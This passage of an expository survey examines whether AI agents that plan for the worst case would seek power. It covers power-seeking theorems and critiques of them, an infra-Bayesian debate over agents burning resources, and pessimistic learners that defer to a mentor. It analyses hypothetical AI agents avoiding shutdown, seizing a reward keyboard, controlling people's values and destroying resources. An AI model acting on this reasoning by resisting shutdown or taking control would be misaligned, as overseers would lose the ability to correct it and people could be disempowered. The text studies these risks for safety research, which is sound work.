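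Planning for the worst case makes a robust position more valuable. Suppose a bus gets to the airport on time with a probability between 0.7 and 0.95, with a best guess of 0.9, and a taxi would always get a traveller there on time if the bus broke down. Carrying taxi money protects a traveller without requiring them to own the bus company. It adds 0.1 to the chance of arriving on time for a traveller who uses the best guess, and 0.3 to the guaranteed minimum chance for one who plans for the worst case.

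The money is less useful if the taxi might fail along with the bus. As Levinstein and Rushing point out, both depend on traffic, while a train might depend on track maintenance. If every late bus might be due to a jam that would also stop the taxi, the money doesn't raise the guarantee above 0.7. Spare options protect a worst-case agent only if no single cause in its model set can remove them all. When all of an agent's options depend on the same people and it can't leave, gaining some control over those people may be the only way to raise the guarantee.

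Levinstein and Rushing accept a version of this. They say that taking over the world could be one of an AI's best options if it saw humans, or another AI that humans might build, as a genuine threat to its survival, or if it needed large amounts of a raw material that people also need. But an AI without a body might want people around to trade with, and its reliance on electricity and the internet could make a takeover harder. They estimate a 25 per cent chance that an advanced AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

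### Counting the goals that favour power

An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can still ask which positions would suit many different goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this question into mathematics. They define the power of a state by averaging the best achievable reward over many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big].$$

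Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest total the agent can get from state $s$ if its reward function is $R$. The definition subtracts the reward for the present state, which the agent can't change, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state has power 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can stay where it is or move to another state and stay there has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

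The theorems cover agents that act optimally in a Markov decision process with finitely many observable states. They also require a symmetry in the environment. One of two actions must lead to a region containing a copy of everything the agent could do after the other, with different states in the same roles. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way. At least as many of these versions favour the action with more options as favour the other. Such models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, so an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will tend to avoid it.

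Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They write that they do not yet formally understand whether seeking power, in their sense, tends to disempower other agents.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems are far too weak to support the argument for catastrophe. That argument depends on many agents seeking so much power that getting it would permanently disempower humanity, but the theorems show at most that agents tend to resist being switched off. An agent can also find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Thorstad, for example, would find more money useful but would not rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it.

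Thorstad also questions the method of counting. Suppose designers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it counts sheep. By the theorem's count, most reward functions would now favour Dreamland. If agents would really go there, designers have an easy remedy for power-seeking. But if agents would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, the number of states is a poor guide to what they will do. Thorstad adds that it matters little whether an agent would behave differently if its rewards had been assigned to other states. A person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had those values the other way round, and training may shape an AI's values in a similar way. The Dreamland objection seems more damaging, because it shows that the count depends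 on how finely the modeller divides up the world.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more general version of the claim. Tarsney defines an agent's power as the set of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. If one option gives an agent every lottery that another does and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose the option with the larger set. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose that option. But most real choices open up some lotteries and close off others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. The prediction that an agent will pursue power is firmer when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any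 outcome would suit almost any goal.

### From expected reward to guaranteed value

All these results are about agents that maximize expected reward or utility. They hold unchanged for a maxmin agent that knows all the odds, but when it doesn't know them, some parts of the argument become stronger and others fail.

Having more options can harm a maxmin agent whose model set isn't rectangular, though it can never harm an expected-utility agent. Before the toss, a bettor relying on Raiffa's coin would pay up to a dollar to remove the option of betting on the known urn, which has 49 winning balls, because they would otherwise switch to it after the toss. With a rectangular model set, the bettor never wants to change a plan halfway, and more options can't lower the guaranteed value unless trying to get them provokes someone, as buying the sluice did.

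The counting argument depends on what the agent is uncertain about. Imagine three permanent states with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, which can be assigned to the states in six ways. Shutting down leads to one of the states. An agent that keeps running can aim for either of the other two, and its best guess is that it will always reach the one it aims for. An agent that acts on this best guess avoids shutdown in four of the six cases, those in which shutdown doesn't have the highest reward.

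A worst-case agent may doubt its own success. If its model set includes a success rate as low as 0.3, with every failure landing it in the state it didn't want, then aiming for 1 and risking 0 guarantees an expected value of only 0.3. Shutting down for a sure 0.5 is better, so the agent now avoids shutdown only when shutdown is worth 0. But an agent that cares about what happens after it shuts down may also doubt what others will do. If they might bring about an outcome worth 0, shutting down guarantees only 0, and the agent keeps running in all six cases.

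| What the worst-case agent doubts | Cases in which it avoids shutdown |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 of 6 |
| Whether it will reach the state it aims for | 2 of 6 |
| That, and what others will do after it shuts down | 6 of 6 |

The tendency found by Turner and colleagues therefore holds only if the options match and the agent's doubts about them match too. Their models give shutdown a fixed reward, so it is as safe as the miller's job in town. Shutdown would be that safe for an agent that could hand its work to a mentor it trusted, but not for one that feared its successors.

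Near-absolute power, like the wizard's control of the river, is worth at least as much to a worst-case agent as to a best-guess one if somebody hands it over, but winning it is harder to justify. Tarsney shows that an expected-utility agent will risk a bad outcome to reach a more powerful position if the risk is small enough. A worst-case agent uses the highest chance of failure in its model set, which for the courtier's climb was 65 per cent instead of 40.

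Worst-case planning also affects which kind of power an agent wants. Tarsney compares the ability to rule out any one outcome with the ability to make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes worth 0, 1/9, 2/9 and so on up to 1, ruling out the worst gives an average of 0.556 and favouring the best gives 0.583, so the best-guess agent prefers to favour the best. If the opponent can move up to a fifth of the probability to the worst outcome that is still possible, both abilities guarantee an average of 0.467. If the opponent can move more than a fifth, the worst-case planner prefers to rule out the worst outcome, which it might do with a veto over a rival or an insurance policy.

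### Leaving less to chance

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* comes closest to giving a reason why agents might avoid unpredictability itself. Gallow finds that agents with randomly selected desires are biased towards choices that leave less up to chance, towards keeping the desires they have, and towards choices that give them more options later. Gallow concludes that these biases lend at best weak support to the idea that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

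A small example shows how such a bias can arise without any dislike of risk. An agent has three options. Two each guarantee a different outcome, and the third is a fair coin toss between two further outcomes. If the agent's values for the four outcomes are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the coin toss is its best option only 29 per cent of the time, rather than 33 per cent, because the average of two values is less likely to be very high than a single value.

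Ambiguity makes the bias much stronger. If the agent knows nothing about the odds of the toss and plans for the worst, it values the third option at the worse of its two outcomes and chooses it only 17 per cent of the time. But command of the guard and the post in the provinces both leave less to chance than ten years at court. A worst-case agent also cares only about chance that affects its own payoff.

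Leaving less to chance can conflict with keeping options open. A courtier who accepts the post knows what life will be like but gives up the chance of high office. Thorstad cites Gallow's argument that disempowering people might also close off options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

Tarsney points out that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. Friends who order a pizza together, each willing to go along with whatever anyone suggests, all have absolute power over the toppings. A worst-case agent couldn't rely on that willingness, because its model set might include a friend who insists on anchovies. It would then have much less power by its own measure than by Tarsney's, and more reason to want the friend out of the decision, though it could also order a separate pizza.

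## Burning resources so that an opponent cannot use them: a dispute about infra-Bayesian agents

In August 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that learn about the world and plan for the worst about the parts they can't model. They call the imagined opponent "Murphy". A reader of their introduction later asked whether such an agent would want to destroy energy and other resources to leave Murphy less to use against it. That would be an extreme way of taking control, because everyone else would lose the resources too. Appel replied that it usually would not, but the reply relies on a prior over model sets, which plain maxmin lacks.

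### Averaging over worst cases

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy explained why the theory needs model sets. Nearly all theoretical work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) calls this assumption extremely unrealistic, partly because no agent can hold a hypothesis more complex than itself. The real world contains the agent and often other agents that are just as complex. A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all simple is therefore wrongly certain that the world is simple.

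An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the others could be anything. The hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that fit this description, and the agent judges a plan by the worst of them. It then averages these worst cases, using a prior over its hypotheses:

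$$V(\pi)=\sum_i \zeta_i \,\min_{e\in H_i}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,e}[U].$$

Here $\pi$ is the plan, $H_i$ is a hypothesis, $e$ is one of the environments in it, $\zeta_i$ is the weight of the hypothesis and $U$ is the payoff. The agent is a best-guess agent if every hypothesis contains a single environment, and a maxmin agent if there is only one hypothesis.

Kosoy points out that the agent can also merge its hypotheses into one set by averaging one member of each, weighted by the prior. The bettor who thought that Ellsberg's unknown urn held between 40 and 60 red balls could have reached that range by giving a weight of 0.8 to the hypothesis that the urn is balanced and 0.2 to the hypothesis that it could hold any number of red balls. The merged probability of drawing red then runs from $0.8\times0.5=0.4$ to $0.8\times0.5+0.2=0.6$, so the bettor values a 100-dollar bet on red at 40 dollars. A maxmin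 bettor who considered both hypotheses without weighting them would have to allow for an urn with no red balls, and would value the bet at nothing. The moderately worried miller was infra-Bayesian in the same sense, with a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ on the best guess and $\varepsilon$ on the worst case.

The prior also lets the agent choose between plans even when it considers hopeless possibilities. Suppose it gives 95 per cent to the hypothesis that a gambling machine works normally, and 5 per cent to the hypothesis that anything could happen, including a meteor strike that kills it. If the meteor makes every plan worth 0, the second hypothesis adds the same amount to the value of each plan, so the agent chooses as if it had ignored that hypothesis. A hypothesis that gave every plan the same high value would not affect the choice either. A plain maxmin agent would value every plan at 0 and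 have no reason to prefer one.

One critic objected that some actions might still be worthwhile if a meteor was coming, so a worst-case agent would spend much of its time on tearful goodbyes. Appel agreed that this would happen if the agent didn't weight the two possibilities. But if the agent gives a normal day a weight of 95 per cent and the meteor 5 per cent, a phone call to its parents is worth making only if it does at least 19 times as much good in the meteor case as it does harm on a normal day. The agent might therefore make a short call, but it wouldn't give up its job.

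### What Murphy owns

The reader's argument about burning resources began with the question of how an agent's actions could limit Murphy. The rule that every second bit is 0 limits Murphy by the same amount whatever the agent does. A rule that the world must always be a legal chess position hardly helps either, because Murphy can answer any move with a position in which the agent is in checkmate. The reader concluded that the agent could limit Murphy only through rules that use something up. For example, if whoever flips a bit must also change one of the first four bits from 1 to 0, each flip by the agent leaves Murphy one fewer flip to make. If all useful rules are like this, the reader argued, a worst-case agent will want to use up resources just to keep them from Murphy.

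Appel replied that Murphy is a name for the minimum in the formula and has no resources to lose. Stated without Murphy, the proposal is only that an agent should spend resources to guard against bad possibilities, which Appel called ordinary risk aversion. Appel granted that the chess rule was too loose to guide anyone, and said the agent would ignore such a hypothesis and concentrate on those under which its choices mattered.

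The reader then replaced Murphy with a possible real enemy, a hidden superintelligence that wants the opposite of what the agent wants and that the agent can never rule out. The reader accepted that if such an enemy could punish every action equally, it would not affect the agent's choice. But under the known laws of physics the enemy would need energy to do harm, so burning energy would limit the damage. To an agent that expects the worst, preventing the worst possible act could be worth as much as bringing about the best. The reader called the result "entropy-bombs".

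This version is stronger because the enemy is now part of a hypothesis about the world. Appel accepted that the agent has a reason to burn resources under a hypothesis where the possible harm grows with the available energy, and that this differs from a hypothesis where the agent loses whatever it does. The remaining question was how much weight the agent should give to the first hypothesis.

### The price of burning

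Appel's calculation uses two hypotheses. Under the energy hypothesis, acting normally guarantees 0 and burning the energy guarantees $x_0$. Under the normal hypothesis, acting normally is worth 1 and burning is worth $x_1$, which is lower because the agent could have put the energy to good use. If the weights are $\zeta_0$ and $\zeta_1$, then

$$V(\text{burn})=\zeta_0x_0+\zeta_1x_1, \qquad V(\text{act normally})=\zeta_1.$$

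The agent acts normally if

$$\zeta_1(1-x_1)\ \ge\ \zeta_0x_0.$$

The left side is what burning would waste in a normal world, and the right side is what it would save in a dangerous one, each multiplied by the weight of its hypothesis. With $x_0=0.5$ and $x_1=0.3$, burning is the better choice only if the energy hypothesis has a weight above $0.7/1.2$, or about 58 per cent.

A plain maxmin agent that considers both hypotheses is guaranteed 0.3 if it burns the energy and only 0 if it acts normally, so it burns the energy however unlikely the danger is. Randomizing with a coin that Murphy can't see would help only a little, because the best mixture still burns the energy five times out of six. Appel's reply therefore holds for an infra-Bayesian agent with a sensible prior, but the reader was right about an agent that doesn't weight its hypotheses.

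Burning is less attractive if it might fail or provoke the enemy, as the sluice might provoke the neighbour, because $x_0$ is itself a worst case and either possibility lowers it. At $x_0=0.1$, the agent will burn only if the energy hypothesis has a weight above 87.5 per cent.

Pessimism still makes a difference when the energy hypothesis leaves the payoff uncertain. If having plenty of energy led to a payoff of exactly 0 under that hypothesis, a best-guess agent with the same weights would burn energy under the same condition as the infra-Bayesian agent. But suppose the hypothesis leaves open whether anyone would use the energy for harm, so acting normally could be worth anything from 0 to 1, with a best guess of 0.8. The best-guess agent then never burns energy, because acting normally is better under both hypotheses. The infra-Bayesian agent uses the worst value, 0, and still burns energy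 if it gives the energy hypothesis a weight above 58 per cent.

The agent may also have better choices than these two. Appel suggested that the agent would probably plan to act normally and start burning resources only if things seemed to be going wrong. The next table gives invented values to that plan and to a refuge where the energy can't hurt the agent.

| Plan | Value if harm grows with energy | Value in a normal world | Guaranteed value over both |
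|---|---|---|---|
| Act normally | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Burn now | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Burn only after a warning | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| Withdraw to the refuge | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Without the refuge, the infra-Bayesian agent acts normally if the weight of the energy hypothesis is below 11 per cent, waits for a warning if it is between 11 and 87 per cent, and burns at once if it is above 87 per cent. With the refuge, the agent never burns at once, because withdrawing is at least as good under both hypotheses, and it withdraws if the weight is above 82 per cent. The plain maxmin agent, which burned when it had only two choices, also withdraws, as the maxmin miller does when the job in town is good enough.

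The reader also wondered whether the argument was just a form of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss determines a decision. That depends on the scale of payoffs. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a hypothesis with a weight of 1 per cent can change the value of a plan by at most 0.01. If the enemy could reduce the agent's payoff to −1,000, burning the resources would be the better plan at any weight above 0.07 per cent, so a low prior would offer little protection.

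Appel acknowledged the related difficulty that an agent can invent endless hypotheses of the form "do this or be doomed", and its choice then depends on which has the most weight. Ideal Bayesian agents have the same problem. A long peaceful period does not refute the energy hypothesis either, because an enemy that may do any amount of harm may have done none so far.

### Keeping to the plan

Waiting for a warning works only if the agent will later carry out its plan. The maxmin bettor with Raiffa's coin would have abandoned its plan for a bet on a known urn with 49 winning balls, and would have paid beforehand to have that option removed.

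Infra-Bayesian updating gets rid of this reason for restricting one's own options. Kosoy explained to AXRP that the agent keeps track of how likely it was to end up in its present position and what its plan would have earned otherwise. Suppose the coin lands heads, so that the plan is to bet on red, and let $p$ be the unknown urn's share of red balls, between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent includes the half of its prospects that depended on tails and a bet on black:

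$$\text{red: } \tfrac12(100p)+\tfrac12\cdot100(1-p)=50, \qquad \text{known urn: } \tfrac12(49)+\tfrac12\cdot100(1-p)\ \ge\ 44.5.$$

Betting on red guarantees 50 and switching to the known urn guarantees only 44.5, so the agent keeps to the plan. It has no reason to pay anyone to take the known urn away.

### Blowing up the laboratory

Another critic of infra-Bayesianism imagined an agent that understood all of physics except one particle, which a laboratory was studying. The laboratory processed its data on a badly programmed, insecure computer. The critic predicted that the agent would assume the particle was hostile and had put an adversarial superintelligence on the computer. The agent would then take some extreme measure, such as blowing up the laboratory.

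Defenders answered that an infra-Bayesian agent's prior already includes more informative hypotheses, under which computers and particles behave in familiar ways, so the agent doesn't start in complete ignorance. Under those hypotheses, blowing up the laboratory would leave the agent worse off, as burning energy did in a normal world. This answer works if the familiar hypotheses have enough weight, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they will.

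Appel also distinguished between ignorance that an agent can reduce and ignorance that it can't. If Murphy chooses a coin's bias once, an agent that has to predict the tosses can learn the bias and do well. If Murphy can choose a new bias before each toss, no strategy for predicting the next one from past tosses helps. The opponent that could refill the urn overnight had the same freedom. An agent can make itself safer against the fixed coin just by watching it, but against the changing coin it can only stop betting or take control of the coin.

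The agent assumes the worst case within each hypothesis to secure a minimum reward, which is a more practical purpose than caution. If one of its hypotheses holds, and it can learn which ones do, then in the long run it will earn at least what that hypothesis guarantees. Assuming the best case would give no such guarantee.

### Not knowing what people want

A machine that is supposed to serve people may be unsure what they want. Another reader asked whether an infra-Bayesian machine would treat human values as part of its unknown environment, with Murphy choosing the most discouraging values that the evidence allowed. If so, the machine might spend resources on research into human values to limit Murphy's choices, or it might treat research as pointless because Murphy would make the answer as bad as possible anyway. The discussion didn't settle the question.

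A small example suggests that a maxmin machine would often give up some value to learn what people want. The machine can build a park or a road. One is worth 1 to people and the other is worth 0, but the machine doesn't know which is which. It could also build a footpath, which is worth 0.4 either way. If it can't randomize, it builds the footpath. A reliable survey would raise the guaranteed value from 0.4 to 1, because the machine could then build the right project, so it would give up as much as 0.6 for the survey. A best-guess machine that thought the two possibilities equally likely would expect 0.5 from either project and would give up at most 0.5. If people might answer at random, the survey would guarantee no more than the footpath does, and the maxmin machine would give up nothing for it.

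The machine could also reduce the same uncertainty by controlling people's values instead of learning them, which is more worrying. If its payoff depends on what people want after the building is finished, a campaign that reliably made everyone want a park would also be worth up to 0.6. The campaign would gain it nothing if its payoff depended on what people want now.

One reply to the reader added that the payoff function that makes a worst-case agent behave well may look strange to people, because it has to compensate for the agent's pessimism. That would make it harder for them to check whether the agent had learned their values correctly.

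### Infra-Bayesian agents at the slot machines

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple repeated choices. The agent can weight its hypotheses and combine them, or leave them unweighted and plan for the worst one. With a single model, it made exactly the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian agent on four pairs of slot machines.

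Their next test used two machines whose chances of paying out could change at every step. The first machine's chance always lay between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second machine, which guarantees at least 0.4 a round on average, however well the first seemed to be doing. At worst, it earns 0.3 a round less than it could have, while an agent that always chooses the first machine may earn 0.5 less. But the Bayesian agents they compared it with were each certain of one extreme combination of chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with its belief spread evenly over the range would also have chosen the second machine.

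They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 dollars in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty otherwise. The agent can take the closed box alone or also take an open box containing 1 dollar. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, taking only the closed box yields $10\alpha$ dollars on average and taking both yields $11-10\alpha$, so taking only the closed box is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. The agent chose the better option both above and below that threshold. However, it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so this did not test worst-case planning.

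For an agent that can't model the predictor, Kosoy proposed letting Murphy make any prediction but giving the agent an infinite payoff if the prediction is false. Murphy would never allow a false prediction, so the agent plans as if the predictor will be right. This supports Appel's view of Murphy, since an imaginary reward in a formula couldn't restrain a real enemy.

In the most informative test, one arm paid out 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In a risky world, choosing the better arm also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better, but none to whether the world was safe or risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always choose the arm that currently looks best. Regret is again the shortfall from the best choice in the actual world.

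| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent that badly underestimated the danger, but no better than one with accurate beliefs. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of the accurate Bayesian agent. An agent that chooses the worse arm 99 times, losing 0.4 each time, has a regret of 39.6.

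The burning condition explains these results. The reported figures fit a trap that is triggered once in 100 pulls, so avoiding the better arm gains an average of 9.6 per pull in a risky world and loses 0.4 in a safe one. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm was better would avoid it if the chance of a risky world were above 4 per cent. The agent that did badly had put the chance at 1 per cent. An infra-Bayesian agent with a prior over the two kinds of world would follow the same 4 per cent rule. It would therefore avoid most of the loss in safe worlds, but it would lose its protection if that prior were badly wrong.

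None of these tests could show whether an infra-Bayesian agent would burn resources, because a choice in one round never changed what the agent could do in the next. The agent could protect itself only by picking the safer arm. Aryal and colleagues list multi-step decisions among future extensions.

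## A pessimistic learner that can hand over to a mentor

In the earlier examples, a pessimistic agent usually chose a safer position, such as the job in town or the post in the provinces, but it may also be able to leave a decision to someone else. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed a learning agent that plans for the worst and can hand over to a mentor, either a person or a program known to be safe. They wanted it to avoid disasters that its designers could not describe in advance.

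### Which models count

The agent starts with a countable list of world-models. Each one gives the probabilities of what the agent will observe and earn after any history of actions. The agent gives every model a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it learns. At each step it takes models from the top of the list, heaviest first, until their combined weight exceeds a threshold $\beta$. These models form its model set $M_t^\beta$, and from then on their weights no longer matter. The agent looks for the plan

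$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in M_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected future reward of plan $\pi$ under model $\nu$, on a scale from 0 to 1, with earlier rewards counting for more.

The parameter $\beta$ therefore sets the agent's pessimism. When $\beta$ is close to 0, the agent relies on its most probable model. As $\beta$ approaches 1, less and less probable models can determine its actions. Unlike an infra-Bayesian agent, which weights its worst cases against one another, this agent uses probabilities only to choose which models to consider.

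Imagine an apprentice pilot who can bring a ship into harbour by the usual channel or by a new shortcut.

| World-model | Weight | Value of usual channel | Value of shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shortcut is clear | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| The shortcut hides rocks | 0.08 | 0.7 | 0 |
| A storm will sink every ship | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

A best-guess apprentice who averages over all three models takes the shortcut, which is worth 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the channel. A pessimistic apprentice with $\beta=0.85$ considers only the model in which the shortcut is clear, and takes it too. At $\beta=0.95$ the model set also includes the rocks, and the apprentice keeps to the channel. At $\beta=0.99$ it includes the storm as well, and every plan has a guaranteed value of 0.

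### When the agent defers

The agent also keeps a weighted list of models of how the mentor behaves. To decide whether to hand over, it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their weights, and works out what the mentor would earn. It hands over if this figure exceeds its own guaranteed value by more than a random positive amount, or if that guaranteed value is 0.

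Suppose the random amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and the master pilot would earn 0.8 unless there is a storm. At $\beta=0.85$ the apprentice never hands over, because 0.8 is less than the 0.9 it expects from the shortcut. At $\beta=0.95$ it expects 0.1 more from the master than from flying itself, so it hands over about 5 per cent of the time, and at $\beta=0.99$ it always hands over.

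### As good as the mentor, eventually

Cohen and Hutter's performance theorem needs three assumptions. The true world must be on the agent's list of world-models, the mentor's true behaviour must be on its list of mentor-models, and the agent's actual rewards must stay above some fixed positive number. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the agent's own plan becomes at least as good as the mentor's in the long run, and the agent's chance of deferring falls to zero. The theorem does not bound how long this takes.

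The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose heads or tails, where heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives ½. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is, because it has seen both choices often enough to learn their rewards.

But the theorem compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the agent's current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that an agent that has ruined everything counts as a success by this standard, since a mentor could do no better from that state. Protection against ruin has to come from Cohen and Hutter's other theorem.

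### Never the first to do it

The safety theorem concerns an event $E$, which is any condition that a program could check from the history so far and the latest action. The program must work within set limits on time and memory, and the agent's list must include every world-model that can be computed within related limits, the true one among them. The probability that the agent itself is never the first to make $E$ happen is then at least

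$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world-model. The constant $c_E$ is the weight, relative to the true model's, of a second model that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever.

Until $E$ happens, no evidence can separate the double from the true model, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. If $\beta$ is high enough, the double stays in the model set, and any action that would cause $E$ has a guaranteed value of 0. The agent then either finds something better to do or hands over to the mentor. If the mentor would never cause $E$, then $E$ will probably never happen. This works even if the designers can't define $E$, because the agent's list already contains a double for every event within the limits.

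This can require extreme pessimism. If the true model starts with a weight of 0.1 and the double has a thousandth of that weight, a 99 per cent guarantee requires $\beta=0.999999$. The model set then always includes every model with a weight above one in a million. Cohen and Hutter point out that watching the mentor for a long time first would raise the true model's weight, but even a weight of 1 would relax the requirement only tenfold.

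The theorem also covers only the action that completes the event. In the coin example, an observer who suspects a bias will eventually become 99 per cent sure of it, which would rarely happen if the mentor made all the tosses. A program could easily check for that moment, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave the deciding toss to the mentor, even though the agent made most of the earlier ones. Similarly, a mentor who would never begin a dangerous course of action might complete one that the agent had chosen.

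### Why untried actions look worst

The agent is more cautious about new actions than familiar ones because a model in which a new action ends in disaster can't be refuted until someone tries the action. By contrast, a model in which the usual routine ends in disaster on Friday is refuted by Saturday if nothing has gone wrong. If the mentor tries a new action and the rewards continue, that refutes the model that predicted disaster, and the agent may then take the action itself.

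This counts against taking control by any new means. Cohen and Hutter derive a corollary that, with the same high probability, causing an unprecedented event is never useful to the agent, because the agent's guaranteed value afterwards is 0. Such an agent would not buy a sluice if it had never seen anyone buy one, even if its worst case was a dry river. The central bank similarly left the interest rate alone because a change might have made things worse. But if the mentor regularly bought up sluices, the corollary would not apply to buying them.

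Cohen and Hutter also give an informal argument about an agent whose operators type in its reward at a keyboard. The agent might believe that its reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, or only on what is typed. An ordinary Bayesian agent would gain from testing the second theory by seizing the keyboard, and keeping it could require controlling much else. A pessimistic agent with both theories in its model set expects the seizure to displease the operators, so it assigns the seizure a low guaranteed value. Cohen and Hutter offer this argument as motivation and say it does not settle the matter.

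Worst-case reasoning explains why the agent distrusts its own new ideas, but only part of why it trusts the mentor. In familiar situations, its models come to predict correctly what usually happens, so the guaranteed value of the mentor's ordinary conduct is close to its real value. In a new situation, without such a record, the agent judges its own plans by the worst model but the mentor by a model drawn at random. If the apprentice at $\beta=0.99$ judged both by the worst model, handing over would also be worth 0, because the storm would sink the master's ship too. The apprentice hands over only because the designers broke this tie in the mentor's favour.

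### No mentor, or a doubtful one

No learning rule can guarantee much without help. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two actions brings high reward forever and the other brings low reward forever. The agent has no way to know which is which, so it has to guess, and it can't undo a wrong guess. Plaut and colleagues prove that if what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, it can do nearly as well as a mentor who starts from the same place, while asking for help less and less often. Their measure of performance includes the agent's early mistakes, unlike the one in Cohen and Hutter's theorem.

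A safe way to do nothing can partly replace the mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that sees a situation each round and either abstains, which always earns 0, or follows a ready-made policy that can earn at most 1 but may lose any amount. The policy works well in one known situation, and its reward changes only gradually as situations become less like that one. An agent that always acts on the first round can face an infinite expected loss. The paper's cautious algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the known situation, and stops acting wherever it has evidence that acting does harm. Its average shortfall per round goes to zero if every situation is drawn from the same distribution.

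Caution doesn't help when every situation is unfamiliar. Suppose there are 100 rounds, all at distance 100 from the known case, and the reward for acting is either 1 everywhere or 1 minus the distance. Acting even once could lose 99, while never acting could forgo a total of 100. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee a small shortfall per round in such cases. A maxmin agent would abstain in every round, since that guarantees 0.

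The apprentice pilot example shows how much these supports matter. Suppose the usual channel has silted up and $\beta$ is 0.95, so that the shortcut guarantees 0. A tug could hold the ship on course, which would be worth 0.9 if the shortcut is clear and 0.8 if it hides rocks. In every row below, a best-guess apprentice, who would otherwise take the shortcut alone, would give up at most 0.06 in value for the tug.

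| What else the apprentice can do | Guaranteed value | Maxmin apprentice pays up to |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over to a reliable master pilot | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Wait at a safe anchorage | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Hand over to a master who may be drunk | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Wait at an anchorage that may be fatal | 0 | 0.8 |

A good mentor, like the miller's job in town, removes most of the extra demand for control. That demand returns if the mentor may be unreliable and waiting may be dangerous. But Cohen and Hutter's learner would follow the table only if it had seen tugs used safely before. At a high enough $\beta$, an untried tug would also guarantee 0, and a learner with no mentor would have no reason to prefer any action. Losing its mentor might therefore paralyse the learner instead of making it seek control.

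Off-switch models show how doubts about the person in charge affect whether a machine that maximizes expected payoff will defer. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the machine and the person share a goal but have different information. The machine sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the machine defer less. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a person who makes mistakes. A machine that is certain what such a person wants will disable its switch, so uncertainty is necessary for deference, though it may not be enough.

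Asking for help can be risky. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post by michaelcohen, describes a related learner that imitates people. In the discussion under the post, Kosoy assumes that asking the user can't make safe behaviour unsafe, but says this assumption should be questioned. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asks whether all the well-behaved systems might stop and wait at the same moment. He also worries that the learner could need to ask an enormous number of questions if harmful theories of the person's behaviour have far more prior weight than the true one. A mentor who is reliable one question at a time could still fail if thousands of systems asked for help at once in an emergency.

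### An agent that can't move

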